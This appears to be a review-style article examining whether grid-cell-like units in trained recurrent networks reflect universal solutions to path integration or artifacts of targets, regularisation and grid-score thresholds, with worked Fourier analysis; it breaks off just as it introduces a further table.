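# When brain-like features in trained networks show universality and when they are artifacts

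## Grid cells, path integration and the universality hypothesis

Artificial neural networks sometimes develop units that resemble neurons in the brain without being designed to. This can happen because brains and networks reach the same solution to the same problem, in which case the network helps explain the brain. The resemblance can also be an artifact of how researchers set up, tuned, selected or measured the network. The best-studied case is the grid cell, a neuron in the mammalian brain whose activity tracks where an animal is. The dispute over grid cells also matters for AI, because researchers who study the internals of AI models have to decide whether a mechanism they find in one model will appear in the next.

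### Grid cells and the cells around them

A grid cell fires whenever an animal stands at one of many points that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor, like the corners of equilateral triangles laid edge to edge. May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group in Norway discovered these cells in 2005 in the rat's medial entorhinal cortex. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module share a lattice spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the whole floor. A rat has only a few modules, each with its own spacing. In early measurements, the ratio between one spacing and the next was 1.4 to 1.7, according to a review by Dorrell and Whittington (2026), *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, though it remains unclear whether the ratio is constant.

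Other cells nearby also carry spatial information. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire at only one or two locations in a typical small laboratory enclosure. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* describes their firing fields as often oval or irregular, whereas those of grid cells are rounder and evenly spaced. Head-direction cells fire whenever the animal faces a particular way, wherever it stands. Conjunctive cells fire at the points of a lattice, but only when the animal faces their preferred direction. Neuroscientists call grid cells without such a preference "pure". The term is slightly too strong, because Gerlei, Passlack and colleagues (2020), in *Grid cells are modulated by local head direction*, found that the individual firing fields of a pure grid cell favour certain head directions, which differ from field to field.

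Dorrell and Whittington hold that a theory of grid cells must explain four properties: the hexagonal lattice, the shifted copies within a module, the existence of several modules, and the conjunctive cells. A unit in an artificial network is grid-like if its activity map resembles a grid cell's, whatever the unit does. Finding one shows that the network reproduces the lattice, but not whether it has the other three properties.

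### Path integration

Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Suppose a rat leaves its nest in the dark and runs 3 m east, then 4 m north. Its movements add up to (3, 4), so the nest is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m away, to the south-west. If the rat then runs 1 m west, the total becomes (2, 4) and the nest is about 4.5 m away. Because path integration uses no landmarks, it can't correct errors. If the rat overestimates the first leg by 10 cm, it carries that error into every later estimate.

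Grid cells can store such a running total as a set of offsets, one for each module. On a straight track, for example, the firing fields of one module might repeat every 50 cm and those of another every 70 cm. When the rat has run 75 cm, the 50 cm module is 25 cm into its second cycle and the 70 cm module is 5 cm into its second. An offset of 25 cm in the 50 cm module fits positions of 25, 75 and 125 cm, but the two offsets together fit only one position in any 350 cm stretch. If the rat runs another 40 cm, each module adds 40 cm to its offset and wraps around at the end of its cycle. The new offsets are 15 and 45 cm, which are correct for 115 cm.

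The same step therefore changes a module in the same way everywhere on the track. Dorrell and Whittington argue that this explains the shifted copies. Ordinary place cells would also have a simple update, but every location would need its own cell. Cells with several scattered fields could encode far more locations, but would require learning a separate update for each combination of active cells. Grid modules avoid both problems. They are otherwise a poor choice, because two places that produce the same response in one cell also produce the same response in its whole module. Dorrell and Whittington therefore regard the shifted copies as a sign that the code serves path integration.

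Animal experiments support the link between grid cells and path integration. The review cites mice in which a genetic change disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatially selective cells intact. However, *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* gives reason to think that path integration is more distributed and may not depend on grid cells alone.

### How a continuous attractor network shifts its bump

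A continuous attractor network is a set of neurons whose connections hold a bump of activity in place and allow movement signals to shift it. The simplest version tracks head direction. Its neurons can be pictured in a ring, each exciting its near neighbours and inhibiting distant ones. This leaves a single bump of activity that can rest anywhere on the ring, so its position can represent the direction the animal faces. Two other groups of neurons send their output back to the ring, one shifted slightly clockwise and the other slightly anticlockwise. When the animal turns, one group receives more input than the other, and the bump moves. Researchers have since found a circuit of this kind in the fruit fly.

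Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, built a two-dimensional network model. Each neuron on a flat sheet receives inhibition from a surrounding ring of neighbours, while the whole sheet receives steady excitation. This causes the activity to form separate bumps on a triangular lattice. Each neuron is also assigned a direction. It receives input from head-direction cells for that direction, scaled by running speed, and its outgoing connections are shifted a few neurons toward the corresponding side of the sheet. While the rat stands still, the effects of neurons assigned opposite directions cancel. When it runs north, the neurons assigned north receive the most input and the entire pattern slides. Each neuron then fires whenever a bump passes over it, and a plot of its firing against the rat's true position shows a grid.

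Burak and Fiete simulated a sheet of 128 × 128 neurons with opposite edges joined. In a noise-free run driven by the recorded path of a real rat, the network accumulated less than 15 cm of error over about 260 m and 20 minutes. Its grid spacing was about 48 cm. With realistic variability in the spikes, networks of plausible size tracked position accurately for roughly 10 to 100 m. Burak and Fiete chose the connections by hand, so the model shows that the mechanism works, but not that learning would produce it.

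A sheet whose opposite edges meet is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, so the model predicts that the joint activity of one module in a real brain will stay on a torus even when the animal changes surroundings or falls asleep. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, found such a torus in each of six modules recorded from awake rats, and in most of them during sleep.

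### Training a network instead of wiring one

In the other approach, researchers leave the connections to training. They usually choose a recurrent network, in which the activity of the units at each moment depends on the current input and on their own activity a moment earlier:

g(t+1) = σ(W g(t) + I a(t) + b)

Here g(t) lists the activities of all the units at time t, and a(t) is the movement signal. The matrix W holds the connection strengths among units, I holds those from the input, and b is a list of constants. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

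*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) describes the usual set-up. A computer generates random paths through a square arena 2.2 m wide. The network receives the starting position and then a stream of velocities, and it has to output the position at every step. The training target can encode that position as a pair of coordinates or as the activity of a few hundred simulated place cells, each with a bump of activity centred on its own spot. Some researchers use a Gaussian bump, and others use a difference of Gaussians, which surrounds the peak with an inhibitory trough.

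The loss measures how far the network's output is from the target, and training adjusts the connection weights step by step to reduce it. Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the type of network, the nonlinearity, the width of the bumps and any penalty on large weights. Researchers also pick a seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

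In this set-up, the loss depends only on the network's output and does not directly constrain any internal unit's activity map. The grid-like units that appeared in some of these networks therefore attracted much attention, and led several groups to conclude that path integration alone produces grid cells. To look for such units, researchers run the trained network along many paths, average each unit's activity at each location, and compute a grid score, which measures the hexagonal symmetry of the resulting map.

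### The universality hypothesis

Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile been asking a similar question about networks alone. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent accuracy. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose responses to the same images correlated best with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features recurred across networks and others appeared in only one. Groups of units matched better than single units did. For example, one network might use six units to represent the variety of human faces where another uses five. One unit would then have no partner, even though both networks capture much the same information.

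In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made convergence a general claim: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." By a feature they meant a property of the input that a unit or combination of units responds to, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They had seen curve detectors in four vision architectures, but they called their evidence anecdotal. They explained that correlated responses are not enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same pictures while computing different things. Proper evidence would be the same features, joined by the same pattern of weights, in many models.

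*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality claim. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share common principles but that each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The paper's results from small networks trained on a family of algebra problems supported the weak version and counted against the strong one. The weak version is also harder to refute, because two quite different mechanisms can share a principle if it is described loosely enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) presents universality as a proposal about biological networks too, and grid cells are a natural way to test this.

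Much of interpretability, the effort to work out how AI models compute their outputs, rests on some version of the universality hypothesis. Researchers often study small models because large ones are too hard to take apart, and Chughtai and colleagues point out that the detailed findings carry over to the models people use only if universality holds. If it fails, a circuit found in one model is weak evidence about the next. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, write that efforts to understand large language models would then be practically doomed. Olah and colleagues thought failure would not be "completely fatal", and expected that researchers would concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Their view is more convincing, because a mechanism in a widely used model is worth knowing even if it is unique.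 But researchers would have to start again with each new model, and few would have the resources to do so.

### Four explanations for a brain-like feature

A network may develop a brain-like feature because the task requires it. This is the boldest explanation and the easiest to test, since a single network that performs the task well without the feature would refute it.

A weaker possibility is that the task allows several solutions and that the data or biological constraints favour one of them. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) shows this in a simple memory task. Pressure to keep the weights small leads to a minimal solution in which the recurrent connections act along a single direction, while pressure to keep activity low spreads the memory over many patterns of activity. Dorrell and Whittington defend an explanation of this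 type for grid cells. In their calculations, several grid modules are the best code when the network must path-integrate, neurons are scarce, firing rates cannot be negative, and the measure of coding quality rewards combinations of cells. When neurons are plentiful, place cells are the better code even if the network must still path-integrate.

The feature may also come from the training target or the architecture. A target made of differences of Gaussians favours patterns that repeat at a particular spacing, and some modellers who reported several grid modules had divided their units into modules in advance. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a choice an artifact. Dorrell and Whittington do not think fine-tuning invalidates a model, since the brain could use the settings that work. That defence needs independent evidence that the brain uses them, which is missing for the difference-of-Gaussians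 target. Schaeffer and colleagues note that real place cells lack the inhibitory surround, and the reviewers agree that nobody has observed place cells of this shape.

Finally, the measurement can create the resemblance. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that a map with triangular symmetry can get a high grid score without a repeating pattern. The risk grows when researchers search thousands of units and show the highest-scoring ones. Recordings from brains need the same care. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear in the data, so its appearance may not depend on attractor wiring alone.

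### Levels at which two systems can match

"The network resembles the brain" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

| Level | What the two systems share |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The same outputs for the same inputs, such as accurate position estimates |
| Population geometry | The same overall shape of joint activity, such as a torus |
| Single-unit tuning | Individual units with the same response, such as a hexagonal map |
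| Circuit | The same pattern of connections among corresponding units |
| Algorithm | The same sequence of computational steps, whatever units carry them out |

Similar behaviour is the weakest evidence that networks are similar in other respects. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical hyperparameters learned qualitatively different solutions to the same task. It reduces each network's dynamics to a graph of the computation the network performs, and finds that the networks fall into a handful of classes. Li and colleagues' image classifiers matched more closely in the spaces their units spanned than in the units themselves. Tuning can also mislead, because some trained networks contain grid-like units but appear to track position with band cells, which fire in parallel stripes. Networks with different circuits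 can also share an algorithm, as the algebra networks did.

A match at any of these levels could also be an accident of a single training run. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned to switch between rhythms and developed several different internal structures, even with the same task and loss. The relative independence of the units behind the slow theta rhythm was largely consistent across runs, while other parts of the solution varied. Only repeated training could show which features were consistent.

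## The first reports of grid-like units in trained networks

Between 2018 and 2020, four groups reported grid-like units in networks that they had trained rather than wired by hand. The networks differed in their inputs, architecture and target outputs. Some of the units' patterns were square, others were hexagonal, and others barely formed a lattice.

### Square grids from a coordinate target

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) believed they were the first to obtain grid-like responses by training a recurrent network to navigate. Their network had 100 recurrent units with a tanh nonlinearity, which keeps each unit's activity between −1 and 1. It received the animal's speed and direction at each step and had to output the x and y coordinates of the animal's position. Cueva and Wei ran the experiment in square, triangular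 and hexagonal arenas.

After training, Cueva and Wei inspected the units' activity maps and sorted the units into types. Some units were active at several spots on a regular lattice. Others responded along a wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable but irregular maps. The lattice was usually rectangular in square arenas and closer to hexagonal in the other two. Real grid cells have hexagonal lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggested that this is because laboratory rats have already experienced spaces of other shapes, and that a rat raised in a single square box might develop a square lattice. The network's lattices also repeated only a few times and lacked the variety of spacings found in the brain.

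Cueva and Wei called the general agreement with recordings "strong evidence" that the entorhinal cortex may hold an efficient code for position. However, the grid-like maps formed only when training included both noise and a "metabolic cost". They added random noise to every unit and set the speed input to zero for much of the time (90 per cent in their example), so the network had to hold a position in memory while noise disturbed it. The metabolic cost was a term in the loss equal to the average squared activity of the units. In an earlier conference summary, *Probing the neural representation of space by training recurrent neural networks*, they had listed both as parts of the model without reporting that the result depended on them.

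The task was also not pure path integration, because the simulated animal had to turn at walls, and the resulting change in the input gave the network a clue to its position. Cueva and Wei found that contact with walls sharply reduced the accumulated error, so the error stayed stable over periods at least 10,000 times longer than the training paths.

### DeepMind's network and its dropout layer

A few months later, a larger team based mainly at the AI company DeepMind reported hexagonal patterns in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018). The network's inputs, forward speed and turning velocity, went into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and discards. The LSTM's 128 units fed a layer of 512 linear units, which in turn fed the outputs: 256 simulated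 place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells.

Each target place cell had a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the activities of all 256 cells were scaled to add up to one. The cells were scattered over an arena 2.2 m wide, typically about 14 cm apart. The cell nearest the animal therefore had almost all the activity, and the network's task was close to choosing which of 256 patches of floor the animal was on.

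The trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average after 15 seconds, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Banino and colleagues classed 129 of the 512 linear units, or 25 per cent, as grid-like. The spacings of these units clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, which resembles the separate modules in the brain. When the team retrained the network 100 times from different seeds, grid-like units appeared every time and made up 23 per cent of the layer on average.

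All of these units were in the linear layer, where units have no connections to one another, so they could not hold or shift a bump of activity as the neurons in Burak and Fiete's model do. The LSTM did the path integration, and the linear layer transformed its output.

During training, the team applied dropout to the linear layer, silencing a random half of its units at every time step so that the network couldn't rely on any one of them. Without dropout, the maps had no regular periodic structure. Banino and colleagues reported this, called regularisation (any measure that steers training away from some solutions) "critical", and compared dropout to noise in the nervous system. Yet they also concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". That conclusion is too broad, because a network without dropout is at least as generic and did not develop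 them. In its public announcement, DeepMind (2018) likewise presented the finding as the result of training a network to localise itself from mostly movement-related signals.

The paper also drew attention because the team built the network into a navigation agent that outscored a professional human player in two kinds of maze. This result is evidence about whether the representation is useful, but not about why it formed.

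### Hexagons from a simpler network

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues at Stanford then asked why some networks developed square grids and others developed more hexagonal ones. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), they trained three kinds of network in the same 2.2 m box: a simple recurrent network, a copy of DeepMind's LSTM design, and a single-layer network that took place-cell activity as input and did no path integration.

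The pattern depended on the target and on whether the units could have negative activity. With broad Gaussian place cells as the target, all three networks developed square grids. With a difference of Gaussians, they developed amorphous patterns, with patches of activity that were roughly evenly spaced but formed no regular lattice. The very narrow place cells from DeepMind's experiment also gave amorphous patterns. When the target was a difference of Gaussians and the units could not have negative activity, all three networks developed regular hexagonal grids.

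The expanded version, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, concentrates on a recurrent network of 4,096 ReLU units. The network received velocity in two dimensions and had to output the activity of 512 simulated place cells. The target activity was a difference of softmaxes, a bump 20 cm wide minus one 40 cm wide, each normalised across the population. The loss also included a penalty on large recurrent weights, which mainly helped the network keep tracking position beyond the walls of its training arena, where the activity of DeepMind's network usually froze. The increase in average grid score came from replacing tanh with ReLU, which rules out negative activity, and it occurred at every strength of penalty.

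In their summary, Sorscher and colleagues write that hexagonal grids arise in path-integrating networks "under simple biologically plausible constraints". Non-negative activity is plausible because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. The inhibitory surround is less plausible because real place cells lack one. They interpret the surround as the effect of grid-like cells exciting the place cells for the animal's current position and inhibiting those for neighbouring positions.

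The 2023 paper's LSTM comparison changed more than the target. The settings that gave square grids also had a different optimiser, different layer sizes and a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, 100 times higher than the standard one. Some of the change from squares to other patterns may therefore have come from the training procedure.

### Grid-like units without path integration

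Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found direct evidence that the training procedure affects which grid patterns appear. Using DeepMind's published code, they combined a high or low learning rate with loose or strict gradient clipping, which caps the size of each weight update. Hexagonal patterns appeared only with a low learning rate and strict clipping, the settings DeepMind had used. Four-sided grids began to appear at the higher learning rate and became pervasive when clipping was also loose.

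They also trained a feedforward network, which has no memory of earlier steps, to estimate location from a single 64 × 64 colour image of a room. It was again trained to predict the activity of 256 simulated place cells, and it too developed grid-like maps. A version that combined the image-processing layers with an LSTM developed four-sided grids.

Their boldest claim was that grid-like behaviour also arises in non-spatial tasks. They tested this with two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They first placed every image on a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together. They then scattered 256 simulated place cells over the plane and trained a four-layer feedforward network to output the place-cell activity for each image's position. This turned classification into locating a point on a plane, so the training target was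 spatial even though the images were not.

Even so, no grid appeared, and Li, Deng and Wang describe the result as "non-grid spot-like firing patterns". Their title and their conclusion that grid cells may be a universal representation go well beyond this experiment, which shows only that some units responded to separate patches of an artificial plane.

The table compares the main networks in the four projects.

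| Study | Inputs | Architecture | Target | Constraints in training | Layer with the units | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | Speed, direction | 100 recurrent tanh units | x and y coordinates | Noise, metabolic cost, weight penalty | Recurrent | Rectangular in square arenas |
| Banino and colleagues | Forward speed, turning velocity | LSTM, then 512 linear units | 256 narrow place cells, 12 head-direction cells | 50% dropout, weight penalty, gradient clipping | Linear | Reported as hexagonal, later disputed |
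| Sorscher and colleagues | Velocity in two dimensions | 4,096 recurrent ReLU units | 512 place cells, difference of softmaxes | Non-negative activity, weight penalty | Recurrent | Hexagonal |
| Li, Deng and Wang, room images | One colour image | Feedforward, with ReLU in the image-processing layers | 256 place cells, 12 head-direction cells | Gradient clipping | Feedforward | Grid-like |
| Li, Deng and Wang, digits and photographs | Image or image features | Four-layer feedforward | 256 place cells on an artificial plane | No gradient clipping | Feedforward | Separate spots, no lattice |

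### How researchers compute a grid score

DeepMind's count of 129 grid-like units depends on a multi-step measurement, which Banino and colleagues describe in the supplement to their paper.

To map each unit's activity, the researchers divide the arena into 32 × 32 square bins, each about 7 cm wide, and average the unit's activity within each bin.

Next they calculate the correlation between the map and a shifted copy of itself, using the area where the two overlap, for every possible shift. Plotting these correlations gives a second map, the autocorrelogram. It always has a peak at the centre, where the shift is zero. If the unit's activity forms a hexagonal lattice, six more peaks surround the centre, because six shortest shifts bring the lattice back onto itself.

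The researchers then cut out a ring around the central peak, rotate it, and correlate the rotated ring with the original. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after a turn of 60° or 120° but not after 30°, 90° or 150°. If r₆₀ is the correlation after a 60° turn, and so on, the score is

grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

Suppose a unit has correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 at 60° and 120°, and of −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 at 30°, 90° and 150°. Its score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A square lattice matches itself when rotated by 90°, so the second term is large and the score is low. Because the lattice's spacing is not known in advance, the researchers repeat the calculation for seven ring sizes and keep the highest score.

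Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Li, Deng and Wang subtract the average of the three unwanted correlations from the average of the two wanted ones. The same unit would score about 0.72 by that formula.

### Why a threshold can mislead

To decide which scores count as grid-like, Banino and colleagues compared each unit's activity map with scrambled versions of it. They moved the separate patches of activity to random positions, roughly preserving their shapes, and computed the grid score again. After 100 repetitions, they set the unit's cut-off at the score that only 5 per cent of the scrambled maps exceeded. These cut-offs averaged 0.37 across units. A second baseline, from 500 untrained networks, gave a more lenient cut-off, so they used 0.37.

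About 26 of 512 units would pass this test by chance, far fewer than the 129 that did. But the threshold treats all passing units alike, so a unit that scores 0.38 counts as much as the paper's best examples, which score above 1.1. The choice of baseline matters even more, because a unit can beat its scrambled versions by having a smooth map, without having a lattice. The patches in a smooth map tend to be more evenly spread than patches at random positions, which can crowd together or leave large gaps.

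Sorscher and colleagues used a baseline that is smooth to begin with. They added together waves of random strength in all directions, leaving out any wave with more than 0.0625 cycles per pixel, and cut out maps of 40 × 40 pixels. This low-pass filtering removes fine detail and leaves soft blobs, with at most two and a half cycles across the map. The process involves no animal, task or training, so any hexagonal symmetry in these maps is accidental.

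Sorscher and colleagues scored the maps that Banino and colleagues had published and described the distribution of scores as indistinguishable from that of the filtered noise. Even the 25 most grid-like units did not match the regular hexagonal firing of real grid cells, visually or quantitatively.

The comparison with smooth noise undermines DeepMind's count more than the 100 retrainings support it, since smooth noise would also produce a steady percentage of units above a fixed threshold. The comparison removes the evidence that the maps of the grid-like units were more hexagonal than smooth maps in general. It does not mean that the units were noise, because their maps stayed much the same over the last third of training and the network used the layer to report its position accurately.

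The result may depend partly on the cut-off frequency. DeepMind's grid-like units had an average spacing of 66 cm, or just over three periods across the arena, so the noise maps were somewhat coarser than a typical unit's map. Coarser maps contain fewer blobs, which probably makes it easier for the blobs to form a rough hexagon by chance. Matching the noise to each unit's spacing would make the comparison fairer.

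### What a successful demonstration establishes

The ReLU networks are an existence proof that training can produce regular hexagonal maps in a velocity-driven recurrent network. Burak and Fiete's hand-wired model had left that question open.

The experiments in these papers do not show that path integration causes the hexagonal pattern, because it was neither sufficient nor necessary for one. Sorscher and colleagues trained tanh networks to a low path-integration error, but their grid scores were substantially lower than those of the ReLU networks. When Li, Deng and Wang confined the simulated place cells to one part of the arena, the network still reached a very low loss, but no clear grid appeared. Grids also formed in two networks that did no path integration, the single-layer network and the one trained to estimate its location from a single image.

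Someone who favours the path-integration explanation could reasonably reply that the brain works under constraints that an unregularised network lacks. Neurons are noisy, activity uses energy, and firing rates can't be negative. But this reply attributes grid-like units to the constraints as well as the task, and the constraints required differed between demonstrations. Cueva and Wei's networks needed noise and a penalty on activity. Banino and colleagues' network needed dropout, which they likened to noise. Sorscher and colleagues' networks needed none of these, but relied on non-negative activity and a target with an inhibitory surround.

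Even the most convincing hexagonal patterns reproduced only part of what grid cells do. In a *NeuroAI* commentary on the 2023 paper, Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023) praised its account of which modelling choices produce which lattice, but pointed out that the network learned only one grid spacing. They also noted that the hippocampus and the regions around it do much more than navigate, and asked whether path integration is the only function of grid cells.

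## Theory: how the training target shapes the pattern

In Sorscher and colleagues' networks, the pattern depended on the training target and on whether the units could have negative activity. The theory that explains this was developed from an earlier model that does no path integration. The theory predicts from the target's shape whether a lattice should appear and how far apart its points should be.

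### Grids from place-cell input

In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) simulated an animal wandering a square arena covered by 625 place cells, which all fed a single output unit. A connection grew stronger when its place cell and the output unit were active together, while the learning rule kept the total strength of the connections fixed. A linear network with this rule performs principal component analysis (PCA): it finds the weighted combination of inputs that varies most. The network received no velocity signal and had no recurrent connections, so it could not path-integrate.

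Dordek and colleagues then plotted each learned weight at the location of its place cell. With no constraint on the weights, the plots showed square patterns. When they reset every negative weight to zero during learning, the patterns became hexagonal. Over about 1,500 simulations, the mean grid score was 0.30 without the constraint and 1.07 with it. Algorithms that compute non-negative PCA directly gave almost the same result. The researchers justified the constraint by pointing out that most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory.

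Hexagons also required inputs that averaged zero. Ordinary Gaussian place cells, whose activity is never negative, did not produce them. Hexagons appeared with any of three adjustments to the model: feeding in the change in each place cell's activity from one moment to the next, subtracting a running average from the output, or giving each place cell an inhibitory surround that cancelled its centre. Each adjustment removes the constant part of the signal, which would otherwise dominate learning.

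### Gaussian, DoG and DoS targets

In later work the place cells became the training target instead of the input. Let rᵢ be the distance from the animal to the centre of place cell i. A Gaussian target is a single bump of width σ:

pᵢ = exp(−rᵢ²/2σ²)

A difference of Gaussians (DoG) subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one. The subscripts E and I stand for the excitatory centre and the inhibitory surround, and α is the height of each bump:

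pᵢ = α_E exp(−rᵢ²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−rᵢ²/2σ_I²)

A difference of softmaxes (DoS) has no separate heights. It divides each bump by the total across all place cells j:

pᵢ = exp(−rᵢ²/2σ_E²) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ²/2σ_E²) − exp(−rᵢ²/2σ_I²) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ²/2σ_I²)

Each half of the DoS sums to one across the population, so the whole target sums to zero at every position. If many place cells cover the floor evenly, the sum of Gaussians that normalises each half is roughly constant and proportional to σ². Away from the walls, a DoS is then nearly the same as a DoG whose centre is (σ_I/σ_E)² times as high as its surround. A DoS therefore meets Dordek and colleagues' zero-average condition automatically, while a DoG meets it only if the researcher chooses the right heights for the centre and surround.

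### How learning amplifies some patterns

Sorscher and colleagues noticed that their three architectures had a sub-problem in common. In each, the maps of the hidden units have to add up, with suitable weights, to the maps of the place cells. Let P be a table of target activity with a row for each location and a column for each place cell. G is the same kind of table for the hidden units, and W holds the output weights. The error is then

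E = ‖P − GW‖²

The theory assumes that W always takes its best value for the current G, and that the hidden units' maps are equal in size and uncorrelated. The error then depends on the target only through its correlation matrix, C = PPᵀ. The entry of C for two locations is large and positive if the same place cells are active at both, and negative if the locations are far enough apart that the centre of one cell's bump overlaps the surround of another's.

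For a single hidden unit with map g, reducing the error step by step gives

dg/dt = Cg − λg

where λ keeps the overall size of the map fixed. Activity at one location therefore raises activity at locations with a similar target and lowers it at locations with an opposite one.

Any map is a sum of eigenvectors of C, which are patterns that C rescales without changing their shape. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, sets how fast each pattern grows. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 10 and 9, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each unit of time, and by a factor of almost 150 in five units. Because the total size is fixed, the patterns with the largest eigenvalue eventually make up nearly all of the map.

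If the place cells cover the floor uniformly, C depends only on the distance between two locations. Its eigenvectors are then approximately plane waves, which look like parallel stripes of high and low activity. Each wave's eigenvalue is the squared magnitude of the target tuning curve's Fourier transform at that wave's spatial frequency. Dorrell and Whittington therefore describe the model as a bandpass filter, which lets through one band of frequencies and suppresses the others.

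### Why a ring of frequencies gives a repeating map

The target bumps are round, so waves of the same wavelength have the same power in every direction. On a plot of vertical against horizontal frequency, the strongest waves form a ring around the origin. One wave from the ring gives stripes, two at right angles give a square lattice, and three 60° apart can give a hexagonal one. A mixture of many waves gives patches with a typical separation but no lattice, like the amorphous patterns in Sorscher and colleagues' networks.

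Without further constraints, all of these mixtures reconstruct the target equally well, so the theory does not predict which one will appear. The arena can still favour one. In the theory's simplified box, only waves that fit a whole number of times can appear, and the longest of these run parallel to the walls. A Gaussian has its greatest power at zero frequency, which corresponds to constant activity, so the next strongest waves are those longest ones. Two of them at right angles make a square grid, which is how Sorscher and colleagues explain the squares that appeared with broad Gaussian targets.

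In this explanation, the room partly determines the grid pattern. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, object that real animals' grids hardly change between familiar environments of different sizes. This is evidence against the square grids as a model of the brain, but it does not affect predictions for targets whose preferred wavelength is short compared with the room.

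### Why non-negative activity favours hexagons

Suppose each wave swings between −1 and 1. Two perpendicular waves add up to values between −2 and 2, so a square map needs an added constant of 2 to avoid negative activity. Three waves 60° apart with their crests aligned cannot all reach their lowest point at the same place. They add up to values between −1.5 and 3, so a constant of 1.5 is enough.

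The constant does not help reconstruct a target that averages zero, yet it uses up part of the map's fixed size. The useful waves make up 40 per cent of the hexagonal map's mean square, 33 per cent of a striped map's and 20 per cent of the square map's. Adding weaker waves at higher frequencies can fill in the troughs and narrow these gaps. Dordek and colleagues proved that squares and stripes can reach at most 50 per cent with such additions, and they found a hexagonal map that reaches 51 per cent. The hexagon's advantage is small in this calculation, which assumes a very large arena and a sharply peaked spectrum. But it was enough in their simulations, where networks that started from square or striped weights still ended up with hexagons.

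Sorscher and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. They added a penalty for negative activity and expanded it in powers of g. The terms up to the square do not affect which pattern emerges, but the cubic term does. Averaged over the floor, a product of three waves is zero unless the arrows that represent their frequencies sum to zero. Three arrows of equal length do so only if they form an equilateral triangle, which gives a hexagonal lattice.

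Ruling out negative activity is therefore only one way to get hexagons. Almost any nonlinearity that treats positive and negative activity differently has a cubic term, which should favour hexagons. Tanh treats the two alike and has no cubic term, which fits the lower grid scores of the tanh networks.

The theory also connects trained networks with hand-wired ones. Sorscher and colleagues showed that, with a constraint on each unit's total activity, the learning equation has the same resting states as a continuous attractor network, with C in place of the connections between neurons. Inhibitory connections set the distance between bumps on the sheet of neurons in Burak and Fiete's hand-wired model, whereas the surround of the target sets the distance between patches on the floor in a trained network. The mathematics is nearly the same, but the learned pattern depends on the researcher's target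 instead of the neurons' connections.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a DoG with a centre width of 0.12 m, a surround width of 0.24 m and a centre four times as high as the surround. The Fourier transform of a two-dimensional Gaussian bump is another Gaussian multiplied by 2πσ², so the transform of the target is

p̃(k) = 2π[α_E σ_E² exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I² exp(−σ_I²k²/2)]

where k is the spatial frequency in radians per metre, or 2π divided by the wavelength. With α_E = 4 and α_I = 1, the two multipliers are 4 × 0.0144 = 0.0576 and 1 × 0.0576 = 0.0576. They cancel at k = 0, so the target contains no constant part. Setting the slope of p̃ to zero gives the peak:

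k*² = 2 ln(α_I σ_I⁴ / α_E σ_E⁴) / (σ_I² − σ_E²) = 2 ln 4 / 0.0432 ≈ 64.2

The strongest frequency is therefore k* ≈ 8.0 radians per metre, which corresponds to a wavelength of 0.78 m. The points of a hexagonal lattice are 2/√3 times as far apart as the crests of the waves that form it, so the expected spacing is 4π/(√3k*) ≈ 0.91 m. An arena 2.2 m wide is about two and a half spacings across.

If the two bumps are equally high, the surround outweighs the centre because it covers four times the area, so the power is greatest at zero frequency. The only other peak, at 11.3 radians per metre, has just 1 per cent as much power. The power is now zero at 8.0 radians per metre, where it was greatest in the first case. The constant pattern therefore grows fastest, and the theory predicts no lattice.

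The table gives the results for other heights with the same two widths.

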